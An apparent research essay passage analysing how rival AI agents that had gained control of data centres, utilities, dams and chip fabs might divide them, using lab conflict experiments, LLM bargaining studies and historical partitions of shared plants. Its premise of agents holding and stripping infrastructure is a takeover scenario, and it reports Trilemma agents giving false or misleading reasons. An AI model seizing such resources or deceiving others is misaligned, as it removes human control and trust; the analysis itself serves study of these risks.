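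Large sites also take longer to connect. Epoch AI says requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build lines for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and they can more easily find new users for several smaller connections. The highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt site would need more than one of them or its own power stations. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation.

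With the yearly discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, waiting six months for power reduces the value of a data centre's future output by about 5 per cent, and waiting 55 months reduces it by 38 per cent. Epoch AI expects a training run to lose at most about 5 per cent by being spread over the 23 sites. Medium-sized sites would therefore be the better choice, even for a single owner, if they could get power more than six months sooner than a single large site.

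Developers have nonetheless kept building larger sites. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Agents that controlled the utilities could avoid the paperwork and concerns about bankruptcy, but they would still face the physical limits on building lines, transformers and generators.

Where those limits lead to many medium-sized sites, the hardware is easier to divide. Two agents could take 11 and 12 of the 23 sites, each with a power station nearby, and make up the difference with a side payment. If all the computing were at one 10-gigawatt site, the agents would have to divide the site or trust one side with custody.

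### Dams and main transmission lines

The agents could therefore divide most of the electricity supply by whole stations, losing well under the 20 per cent that a fight destroys in the earlier examples. Large dams are an exception because each depends on one reservoir, and few are similar in size. The agents could each own half of a dam's turbines, but they would still have to agree on when to release the water. They could more easily meter the output and share it, as the owners of the Kariba and Itaipu dams have done.

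Separate dams on the same river may not be fully independent either. PJM's model includes the hours that water takes to travel from an upstream plant to a downstream one. If two agents each held one of these plants, the upstream agent would control when the other could generate.

A main transmission line is a single unit for a different reason. An agent could own the half nearest to its stations, but that half would be useless unless the other half stayed connected. Brooks and colleagues report that the planned North Plains Connector, a 3,000-megawatt line, would be worth 1,800 megawatts of dependable capacity to the western grid and another 1,750 to two regions further east. The total is more than the line can carry at once because the regions tend to need help at different times.

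If each agent had enough power stations on its own side of such a line, both would lose mainly the shared reserve if the line were cut, so neither would gain much by threatening to cut it. But an agent with its data centres on one side and its power stations on the other could lose all its power. Agents would therefore depend less on each other if they divided the stations and data centres into regions that could each supply their own power.

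## Laboratory experiments on prizes that cannot be divided

When only one side can hold a prize, Powell argues that rivals should draw lots instead of fighting, provided the loser will accept the result. Economists have tested whether people do this by paying students to compete for such prizes.

### How the experiments represent a fight

These experiments use a lottery contest, a model of conflict that the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Each side chooses how much to spend on fighting, and neither gets its money back. If A spends a and B spends b, A wins with probability a/(a + b), so spending 30 against B's 10 gives A a three-in-four chance.

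With a prize of 100, A can expect

100 × a/(a + b) − a.

If B spends 25, A does best by spending 25 too, which leaves it with 25 on average. Spending 35 would leave it with about 23, and spending 15 with 22.5. Theory therefore predicts that each side will spend 25 and that a fight will use up half the prize's value.

If the two sides could split such a prize, they would prefer equal halves to a fight as long as the partition loss was no more than 50 per cent, which corresponds to a k of 2. The experiments don't allow a split, so they cover only the extreme case in which half of the prize is worth nothing.

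### A coin flip that either side could reject

Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues put 198 students into pairs for 30 rounds in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2015). In each round, a pair competed for a prize of 100. A computer could first flip a fair coin to decide who got it. If either student refused the result, they fought a lottery contest; otherwise the round ended.

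A student who lost the flip got nothing by accepting the result but could expect 25 from fighting. Theory therefore predicts that losers will always refuse and every round will end in a fight.

Each pair played one of three versions of the game. The computer flipped the coin automatically, only if both students asked, or only if both asked and paid 5 each. The table gives the results for rounds 5 to 29.

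| | Automatic flip | Free flip on request | Flip on request for 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44 | 62 | 92 |
| Rounds with a flip | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the flip | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds without a fight | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Average spending per student in a fight | 28.6 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Average earnings per student per round | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Most losers accepted a result they could have overturned, probably in part because they would meet the same partner again. A pair that always honoured the flip would earn 50 each per round on average, twice what theory predicts from fighting, so a loser could gain by keeping the arrangement going. Some students may also have preferred to cooperate. An AI agent that cared only about output could accept a loss for the sake of later rounds, but not out of a preference for cooperation.

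The fee reduced the number of flips but made losers more likely to accept them. Kimbrough and colleagues think this is because paying signalled a willingness to accept a loss. Students who didn't intend to accept one were less likely to pay, and those who did pay knew that their partner had paid too. Losers accepted the free flip on request 61 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the 58 per cent for the automatic flip. This counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that people respect a procedure more when they have chosen it, because students chose the free flip too.

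A fee this small would not deter cheating in a single round. Suppose a student expects the partner to honour the flip but plans to fight after losing. The student has an even chance of getting 100 and an even chance of a fight worth 25, for an average of 57.5 after the fee. Fighting from the start is worth only 25. Cheating could reduce a student's earnings only because the partner might refuse to cooperate in later rounds.

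This limits what the result implies for AI agents. A student who lost one round began the next as strong as before, with another even chance of winning. An agent that lost a draw for the world's chip plants would face a stronger rival, which is the custody problem again, and might have nothing left to draw lots for. The thirtieth round was the most like a single, final draw, but the researchers excluded it because behaviour changed near the end of the game.

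Results also varied widely between pairs. One pair saw the free flip in every round and never honoured it. In the version with a fee, five pairs never used the flip, yet each pair's joint earnings exceeded 90 per round, the most a pair could earn by paying for the flip and always honouring it. These pairs fought every time but spent very little. If both sides spend only 1, a lottery contest is almost a free lottery, and neither side has to accept a loss voluntarily. Agents could in principle settle a dispute through a low-spending contest like this, but each would be tempted to spend more than the other.

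The stakes were small. The prize of 100 was worth one dollar, and students earned about $25 on average, including a $20 participation fee.

### When one side is stronger

A companion study, *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014), made the coin flip binding, so nobody could reject the result. The 180 students decided before the flip whether to use it. The researchers also made one student in each pair stronger, so that the same spending bought that student a better chance of winning. Halfway through the 30 rounds, strong and weak students switched roles and everyone got a new partner.

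In theory, the stronger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight in a nearly equal pair and an 80 per cent chance in an unequal pair. A fair coin flip is worth 50 to each side. The stronger side should accept the flip in a nearly equal pair, where fighting is worth only 36 to it, and refuse it in an unequal pair, where fighting is worth 64. It should switch from accepting to refusing when its chance of winning a fight reaches about 71 per cent.

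| | Nearly equal pairs | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value of fighting, stronger side | 36 | 64 |
| Predicted value of fighting, weaker side | 16 | 4 |
| Stronger side chose to fight | 33% | 60% |
| Weaker side chose to fight | 13% | 6% |
| Rounds that ended in a fight | 40% | 63% |
| Joint earnings when no flip was available | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Joint earnings when a flip was available | 75.8 | 76.1 |

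As predicted, the stronger side fought more often when its advantage was large. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that a coin weighted in its favour could satisfy both sides. In the unequal pairs, both would do better than by fighting if the coin gave the stronger side a 64 to 96 per cent chance of winning. The experiment offered only a fair coin, so it shows that a lottery with the wrong odds can fail, which is consistent with Powell's argument.

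Nearly equal pairs still fought in 40 per cent of rounds, which is harder to explain. The flip was binding and worth more to both sides, so neither distrust nor strength accounts for these fights. The researchers suggest that students made mistakes, perhaps because the stronger side had little to lose. By fighting, it gave up 14 on average, or 56 cents, and the experiment paid out for only four of the 30 rounds, so the expected cost of a wrong choice was about 7 cents. Agents deciding who gets a chip plant would have far more reason to calculate carefully.

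### Paying the other side not to fight

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, tested buyouts with 104 students, who were paired at random each round to compete for a prize of 60. Before the fight, one student could offer the other a payment to give up the prize. Theory predicts that if they fight, each will spend 15 and make a net gain of 15 on average.

In the binding version, a student who accepted the money could not then fight, so an offer of 15 should have been enough to prevent a fight. In the non-binding version, the student could take the money and fight anyway, so theory predicts that nobody will offer anything and every pair will fight.

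| | No offers allowed | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted offer | – | 15 | 0 |
| Average offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Rounds without a fight | 0% | 68% | 14% |
| Joint earnings, predicted | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Joint earnings, actual | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |

Binding offers prevented about two thirds of fights, while non-binding offers prevented only about one in seven. Most of the gain from non-binding offers came from students spending less in the fights that still took place.

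The non-binding coin flip worked much better than this, preventing up to 54 per cent of fights. One important difference among several is that students in the coin-flip experiment kept the same partner, while in the other experiment a student who took a stranger's money and then attacked was unlikely to face that stranger in the next round.

Students also rejected about a third of the binding offers, even though the average rejected offer was 23.3 and fighting in that version earned only about 3.5 on average. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some students enjoyed winning for its own sake, while others resented an unequal deal from someone who got their role by luck. A sense of fairness can therefore make people refuse a deal that would benefit them, as well as keep one they would gain by breaking. Agents without such feelings might accept more binding offers and honour fewer non-binding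 ones.

When students could not make offers, they spent 29.3 each on average, so each pair used up nearly the whole prize of 60. Overspending is common in lottery contests; Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues cite a review that found it in 28 of 30 experiments. Overspending this much makes almost any settlement better than fighting. Agents that spent only the predicted amount would get more from a fight than the students did, so they would have less reason to settle.

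A later experiment, *Why can't we be friends?* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2014), let some students earn the right to make non-binding offers by doing well in a quiz. Their offers averaged 15.8, compared with 12.3 when roles were assigned at random, and their pairs avoided 23 per cent of fights instead of 16 per cent. But students who had earned their role fought just as hard when the other side accepted their money and attacked as when it refused, while those with random roles spent less on fighting after an accepted offer. The harder fighting cancelled out the benefit of fewer fights, and joint earnings did not improve.

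### Bargaining between language models

Experiments with language models could show more directly how AI agents behave, but few let the agents choose between fighting and settling. In the most common design, used in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade* and similar work, a buyer and a seller exchange offers over several rounds to set the price of one indivisible item. In the version used in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), both get nothing if they fail to agree. The item already has an owner, and neither side can take it by force.

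*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) lets models choose between attack and restraint. Allowing them to communicate reduced conflict by 22.5 percentage points. The paper cautions that the models' behaviour depends on training and prompts, and that they are not substitutes for human decision-makers.

Nobody seems to have compared models with people in a lottery contest. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare the two in strategic games, and none of them uses a lottery contest. It cites a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. Models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical prediction than to how people play. If the same were true of the non-binding coin flip, more capable agents would accept fewer losses than the students did.

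An office simulation comes closer to a dispute over an indivisible prize. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, had AI agents assign tasks on behalf of four employees. Two employees privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, but one of them had to, so their agents competed for the only other place. Most runs ended without a valid assignment because neither agent gave way.

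Some agents offered favours, such as help with a review, in return for the place. Either agent could have ended the deadlock by conceding, but its employee would then have had to work with someone who had harassed her. An agent might be more willing to concede, or to draw lots, if the prize were chips or electricity.

The dispute also made the agents less honest. Of 135 agents running on open-weight models that tried to keep their employee away from the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. The researchers had told the agents in some runs to keep private information confidential, and other agents kept pressing them to explain themselves. Agents that hid their reasons this way would also find it harder to agree on fair odds or a fair payment.

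*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tests seven inexpensive language models in a card game with increasing returns. Players collect sets of four matching animals, and an incomplete set scores nothing. A player's score is the total value of their completed sets multiplied by the number of those sets. The ten sets are together worth 3,850, so a player who completed them all would score 38,500. If two players completed five sets each, their scores would add up to 19,250, no matter who held the more valuable animals. The partition loss is 50 per cent, the same as for an even split when k is 2.

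Over 242 games, the models often bid more than they had or bid against themselves. A simple program that counted cards ranked above six of the seven models. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, completed about four sets per game, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer than two. These results measure how well the models compete, and newer models may do much better. They don't show whether the models would rather settle, because players can't agree to pool their sets and share the score. Contests over cards also don't destroy anything, because the two sides exchange the coins they offered.

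None of these experiments tests partition loss directly, but a small change to the coin-flip experiment would. Before fighting, each pair could choose a split that paid both sides the same amount, somewhere below 50. A payment of 43.5 each would represent a k of 1.2, and 35 each a k of 1.5. In theory, evenly matched players would prefer the split to a fight until the payment fell below 25. Researchers could lower the payment in steps to find the loss at which people, or language models, actually start to fight.

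## Historical cases: what became of plants and programmes when alliances ended

Governments and companies have had to settle who keeps bomb plants, steelworks, dams and chip fabs, with far more at stake than a dollar a round. These cases help show which arrangements last once the partners need each other less. They can't show how large a partition loss has to be before rivals prefer to fight, because the parties did not go to war over the plants themselves.

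### The British-American atomic programme

By the summer of 1942, British research had progressed far enough for the government to consider building full-scale plants for an atomic bomb. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945) explained that the plants would have been so large that Britain could not build them without disrupting its existing weapons production. The United States built them instead.

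Roosevelt and Churchill set the terms of their countries' collaboration on the atomic bomb in August 1943. Their agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), gives the partition loss as a reason for building in one country, since duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be "an improvident use of war resources". A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials. Scientists working on the same problems would share everything they learned, but the two sides would share information about building and running the large plants only where this helped to finish the bomb sooner. The US president would decide what commercial benefits Britain got after the war.

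Britain therefore had a say in the programme but did not hold the plants and had no firm right to the engineering knowledge gained from running them. At Hyde Park in 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. In November 1945 their successors, Truman and Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada that called for "full and effective cooperation".

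Britain and the United States soon disagreed about whether the Americans had to help Britain build atomic plants after the war. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper by Arneson, describes how Britain announced that it would build its own reactors to make plutonium and asked for help. American officials worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Truman recalls Attlee's argument that the engineering knowledge had accumulated in American hands only because the allies had agreed to build the plants there. Truman replied that the wartime agreement had never obliged the United States to help Britain build a plant after the war, and that he would not have signed the memorandum if anyone had told him it did.

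In August 1946, Congress barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). The law also banned exchanges of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Only a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement that Congress approved later could override it, and the wartime promises were neither. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (Douglas, 1947) reports that when Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained in 1947 that the United States had not kept those promises, the American ambassador answered that the law bound his government.

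Britain's share of uranium ore still gave it some leverage. In July 1946 the allies had provisionally agreed to split new supplies equally. Britain had no large plants to supply, so it built up far more ore than it needed while the American programme ran short. The two sides made a new arrangement in January 1948. Arneson reports that the United States then consistently got most of the ore, and that British stocks fell to what current work required. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, but they interpreted these more narrowly than Britain wanted. Britain had brought the Americans back to negotiations because it controlled an essential input, but it gave up most of its stockpile without getting the plant designs it had asked for.

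The two countries then ran separate programmes, and Britain tested its first bomb in 1952. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes how they restored broad cooperation with a treaty in July 1958. By then Britain had developed a hydrogen bomb and had more to offer. Nonproarchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) reports that the governments were amending the treaty to run indefinitely.

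The delay was at most roughly the six years between the Act and the British test, since Britain would have needed several of those years even with American designs. With the yearly discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, waiting the full six years for a plant would remove about 47 per cent of the value of its output.

### German factories moved east

After defeating Germany, the Allies took reparations partly in machinery. The Soviet Union could remove what it liked from its own occupation zone and was also to get a quarter of the plants dismantled in the West, according to Time's *From Yalta to Paris*. One of these was Krupp's metallurgical works at Essen-Borbeck, which had opened only in 1929.

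Historians have raised their estimates of the removals since Soviet records became available. Rainer Karlsch had earlier estimated that up to 2,500 plants were dismantled in the Soviet zone, but in a chapter of Eckart and Roesler's *Die Wirtschaft im geteilten und vereinten Deutschland* (1999) he reports that complete Soviet lists suggest about 3,400. Arnold's *Demontagen in der SBZ und Berlin 1945-1948* (2005) gives about 3,470 sites and 5.1 million tonnes of material. Aufbau Verlage, which published Karlsch's book on the subject, puts the loss at about a third of industrial capacity in the east and 3 to 5 per cent in the west.

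Two American officials drove round Berlin in July 1945 to see machinery being removed. *The Representative on the Allied Commission on Reparations (Pauley) to the President* encloses their report, which describes an electrical plant with less than 10 per cent war damage whose lower two floors were almost empty. At one station, 200 to 300 machine tools were waiting beside four flat wagons. Soldiers had wrapped motors and bright metal parts in oiled paper, but the officials thought this would not protect the machines outdoors for long.

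Nobody measured how much of the machinery's value survived the move. The CIA's *Industrial Dismantling in the Russian Zone* (1950), which draws on German publications, says that in 1945 the removal teams worked faster than the railways could carry the loads. They piled equipment at depots near the Soviet border, where much of it fell into ruin. The teams were also pulling up the railways, and Lotysz, in *Factories on rails*, estimates that they had taken half of the zone's track by 1947. The CIA's *Square Miles of Rusting Equipment* (1953) relays a former prisoner's account of uncovered machinery spread over square miles at a rail junction in 1951. That account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier reports. Some equipment did reach working factories and helped rebuild the Soviet metals industry.

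The German estimates suggest that the exchange was poor. Soviet officials credited Germany only with what the parts were worth for reassembly, and they valued plants built before 1930 at nothing. For newer plants, dismantling cost at least as much as the value credited. This overstates the waste, because the Soviet Union had an interest in crediting little, but the plants had still been worth much more as working factories.

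The removals also reduced the value of what stayed behind. The CIA's report estimates that the Soviet Union took about 14 billion Reichsmarks' worth of movable equipment and left 7 billion. It adds that the remaining third was worth less than this figure suggests, because the teams had taken the best machines and disrupted production chains, so some intact plants could not operate. Another estimate put the removals at 6.3 billion, partly because it excluded wartime investment. Some economic historians have argued that dismantling benefited eastern Germany by forcing it to modernise. Karlsch objects that, if so, the industries that lost everything, such as aircraft and steel, should have had the best prospects.

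Much of the haste came from doubt about who would keep control of the plants. According to the CIA's report, the Soviet Union feared a conflict with the western powers and wanted to act before the allies agreed on reparations. Lotysz adds that the western powers could not claim anything already removed. If a machine keeps a quarter of its value when moved, moving it is worthwhile when its owner has less than a one-in-four chance of benefiting from it where it stands. Two AI agents that each expected to lose access to a site might strip it for the same reason, even if both would have gained by leaving it intact.

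Soviet policy changed once control of the zone looked more secure. In September 1946 the administration transferred about 130 large plants to Soviet corporations, which ran them in place. Gisborne Herald's *Soviet Trusts* (1946) puts the number nearer 200 and says that German workers ran the machines in three shifts a day. Time's *East German Recovery* dates the switch from taking plants to taking profits to 1950, and removals continued alongside the new policy. The Soviet Union had in effect moved from dividing the assets to taking their output, which it could do because its army held the zone.

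### Coal and steel under a common authority

Western Europe took a different approach to the heavy industry of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region. French steelworks in Lorraine had iron ore nearby but needed German coal and coke, so dismantling the Ruhr or cutting it off would have hurt French industry as well. France also feared that whoever controlled the Ruhr could rearm.

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under one authority, so that war between the two countries would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries signed the Treaty of Paris in April 1951. The treaty left every mine and mill with its existing owner. It abolished tariffs and quotas on coal and steel traded between members, and banned sellers from charging buyers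 more because of their nationality.

A High Authority independent of the governments could demand information from companies, fine them and charge a levy on their output. A court heard disputes. West Germany accepted these limits partly because they replaced harsher ones that applied to the Ruhr alone. The arrangement lasted its full 50-year term, until July 2002, by which time the European Union had absorbed most of its work.

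Each country kept physical custody of its own plants, as in the split-custody scheme described earlier. But the members did not have to enforce the bargain alone, because American troops were stationed in West Germany and the United States strongly supported the plan. The High Authority was also weaker than its formal powers suggested. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the member governments refused.

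### Money in place of India's ordnance factories

When Britain divided India in August 1947, all 16 of its ordnance factories, which made weapons and ammunition, were in the territory that stayed with India. The two new states could divide rifles and vehicles roughly in proportion to their forces, but moving a few of the factories, or half the machinery from each, would have interrupted production and left both sides with incomplete plants. India refused to give up any factories, and under a settlement later that year Pakistan was to receive 60 million rupees towards building its own.

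The main weakness of this buyout was the delay. Pakistan opened its first ordnance factories at Wah in December 1951, more than four years after partition. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a wait that long removes over a third of the value of a plant's output, so a payment that covered only construction would not have fully compensated Pakistan. The delay mattered more because fighting between the two countries had begun in Kashmir within weeks of partition.

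Enforcement was weak too. The British commander responsible for dividing the armed forces closed his headquarters at the end of November 1947, months ahead of schedule. In January 1948 India held back 550 million rupees that it owed Pakistan from the colony's cash reserves, because it expected Pakistan to spend the money on the war. India released the money within days, after Gandhi began a fast. A seller that relies on later payments risks having them withheld whenever the buyer expects it to spend the money on weapons.

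### Two dams that stayed whole

The Federation of Rhodesia and Nyasaland, a British-ruled union, borrowed $80 million from the World Bank to build the Kariba dam on the Zambezi, on what is now the border between Zambia and Zimbabwe. When the Federation dissolved at the end of 1963, the territories on either side kept the dam and its power station under a corporation they owned equally. Neither could have taken half of the reservoir, and both still had to repay the World Bank.

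The agreement faced a hard test in 1965, when Southern Rhodesia's white minority government illegally declared independence. Zambia, by then independent under majority rule, opposed the declaration, but its copper mines depended on the only power station, which was on the southern bank under Rhodesian control. Zambia asked Britain to send troops to secure the station. Britain sent fighter aircraft to Zambia but did not seize the station.

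Rhodesia could have cut off Zambia's electricity but kept supplying it. Rhodesia earned money from the supply, and stopping it would have risked British intervention without adding much to its military strength. Zambia still did not want to depend on Rhodesia's restraint, so it built a large hydroelectric station at Kafue Gorge in the early 1970s and another on its own side of Kariba a few years later. Growing demand would have justified some of this capacity anyway, but Zambia spent part of the money to free its supply from Rhodesian control.

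Zambia and Zimbabwe have divided the turbines and the water but not the dam. The Zambezi River Authority, which the two countries own jointly, has managed the dam and reservoir since 1987. Each country runs the power station on its own bank and receives an equal share of the water. In November 2022 the authority told Zimbabwe's station to stop generating for the rest of the year because the station had used more than its share.

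Brazil and Paraguay share output more directly at Itaipu, a 14,000-megawatt dam on their border. Their 1973 treaty gives each country half of the electricity, and a company they own equally runs the plant. Half of the 20 turbines generate at the frequency of Paraguay's grid and half at Brazil's. Paraguay uses much less than its half, and the treaty required it to sell the rest to Brazil. With only one permitted buyer, Paraguay could not test whether the price was fair. An equal right to output can therefore be worth much less to the party with fewer uses for it. In 2009 Brazil agreed to triple its yearly compensation to Paraguay, from about $120 million to $360 million. The treaty's financial terms came up for revision in 2023, once the plant's construction debt had been paid off.

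### Chip plants owned by competitors

Toshiba and the American company SanDisk have made flash memory together in Japan for more than 20 years but compete to sell it. They set up joint ventures in 2004, 2006 and 2010, with Toshiba holding 50.1 per cent of each and SanDisk 49.9 per cent. The ventures own production equipment, but Toshiba's memory business, now called Kioxia, owns the buildings and runs the fabs. Each partner takes half of the ventures' wafers and pays half of their fixed costs, even if it orders fewer wafers. The companies also share the cost of developing new processes.

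Separate plants would have duplicated that development work and the fixed costs. The output divides easily, because each company can package its half of the wafers into its own products. Neither partner can avoid its share of the costs by cutting its orders, so both have a reason to keep the fabs busy.

The most serious dispute in the memory-chip ventures between Toshiba and SanDisk was over a change of partner. In 2017, losses in its nuclear business forced Toshiba to sell its memory division. Western Digital, which had bought SanDisk the year before, argued that the sale needed its consent. Toshiba ran the plants, so it was then able to block Western Digital's staff from shared technical databases. Western Digital went to court and to arbitration, and the two companies settled that December. Toshiba completed the sale, and Western Digital stayed in the ventures with longer contracts.

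Sandisk became a separate company again in February 2025. In January 2026, Sandisk and Kioxia extended their agreement for the main site at Yokkaichi by five years, to the end of 2034, and Sandisk agreed to pay Kioxia $1.165 billion for manufacturing services and continued supply. So although the partners share the wafers equally, the one with custody of the plant can charge the other for staying in the arrangement, but only when a contract comes up for renewal.

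Intel and Micron formed a joint venture in 2006 to make flash memory, with Micron holding 51 per cent and Intel 49. In 2012 Intel sold Micron its interest in a Singapore fab, leaving a plant in Lehi, Utah, as the venture's main asset. By 2018 the companies wanted different things from future generations of memory and decided to stop developing them together.

Intel and Micron's contract gave Micron the right to buy Intel out of their joint venture, so they did not have to negotiate from scratch over who would leave. Micron exercised that right in January 2019 and completed the purchase in October for about $1.25 billion, which included debt that the venture owed Intel. Intel could continue buying from the plant for a limited time. In 2021 Micron sold the plant to Texas Instruments for $900 million because it thought the market for the memory made there was too small. A year later, Intel abandoned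 its own products based on that memory.

The buyout worked because Micron had money from outside the venture and Intel could enforce payment. AI agents that lacked both advantages could still agree on buyout terms, as Intel and Micron did in their contract, before knowing which of them would want to leave.

### Custody, enforcement and power

The table compares the cases by who held the plants, who could enforce the bargain, and whether holding the plants strengthened a party against its partner.

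| Asset | Custody | Enforcement | Strengthened the holder? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic plants | United States | None that bound Congress | Yes | Most sharing stopped from 1946 to 1958 |
| Factories in the Soviet zone | Soviet Union | None | Yes | Hasty removal, then use in place |
| Coal and steel | Each member held its own | High Authority, court, US support | Yes | Common market for 50 years |
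| Ordnance factories | India | Weak after November 1947 | Yes | Money in place of plants |
| Kariba | Southern Rhodesia at first | Lender and Britain, both weakly | Slightly | Dam still jointly owned |
| Itaipu | Joint company | Treaty | Slightly | Output still shared |
| Toshiba and SanDisk fabs | Toshiba, now Kioxia | Courts and arbitrators | Slightly | Yokkaichi agreement extended to 2034 |
| Intel and Micron fabs | Mostly Micron | Courts | No | Buyout in 2019 |

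In three of the four cases where the asset had clear military value, one party had custody, nobody could make it share, and it kept the plants or carried them away. In the fourth, coal and steel, each country held its own plants and an outside power supported the bargain. This fits the theory that sharing fails when custody would shift power too far.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because agreements over assets with little military value also tended to be better enforced. The Kariba dam helps to separate the two factors. Its owners became enemies, one of them held the only power station, and no court could give orders to a government that had rejected British rule. They still shared the dam, which suggests that joint ownership of an asset with limited military use can survive poor enforcement. But Zambia's copper also gave Britain a reason to care, and we can't tell from one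 dam which factor mattered most.

These eight cases were chosen for their relevance to shared plants, so a random sample of broken partnerships might look different. The companies all operated under national courts. Most of the governments had outside powers, lenders or allies to consider, and all could get machines and fuel from elsewhere. Victorious AI agents would have no such courts, outside parties or suppliers. The companies and governments also had many other interests, so losing a plant seldom threatened their survival.

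None of these assets could improve itself. Dams and steelworks do not design their successors. The atomic plants came closest, because the party with custody learned from running them how to build the next plants more easily. Copies of existing models and designs would give an excluded AI agent a better start than Britain had in 1946. But a rival with custody of most of the training hardware could extend its lead with each new model, perhaps much faster than the United States did.
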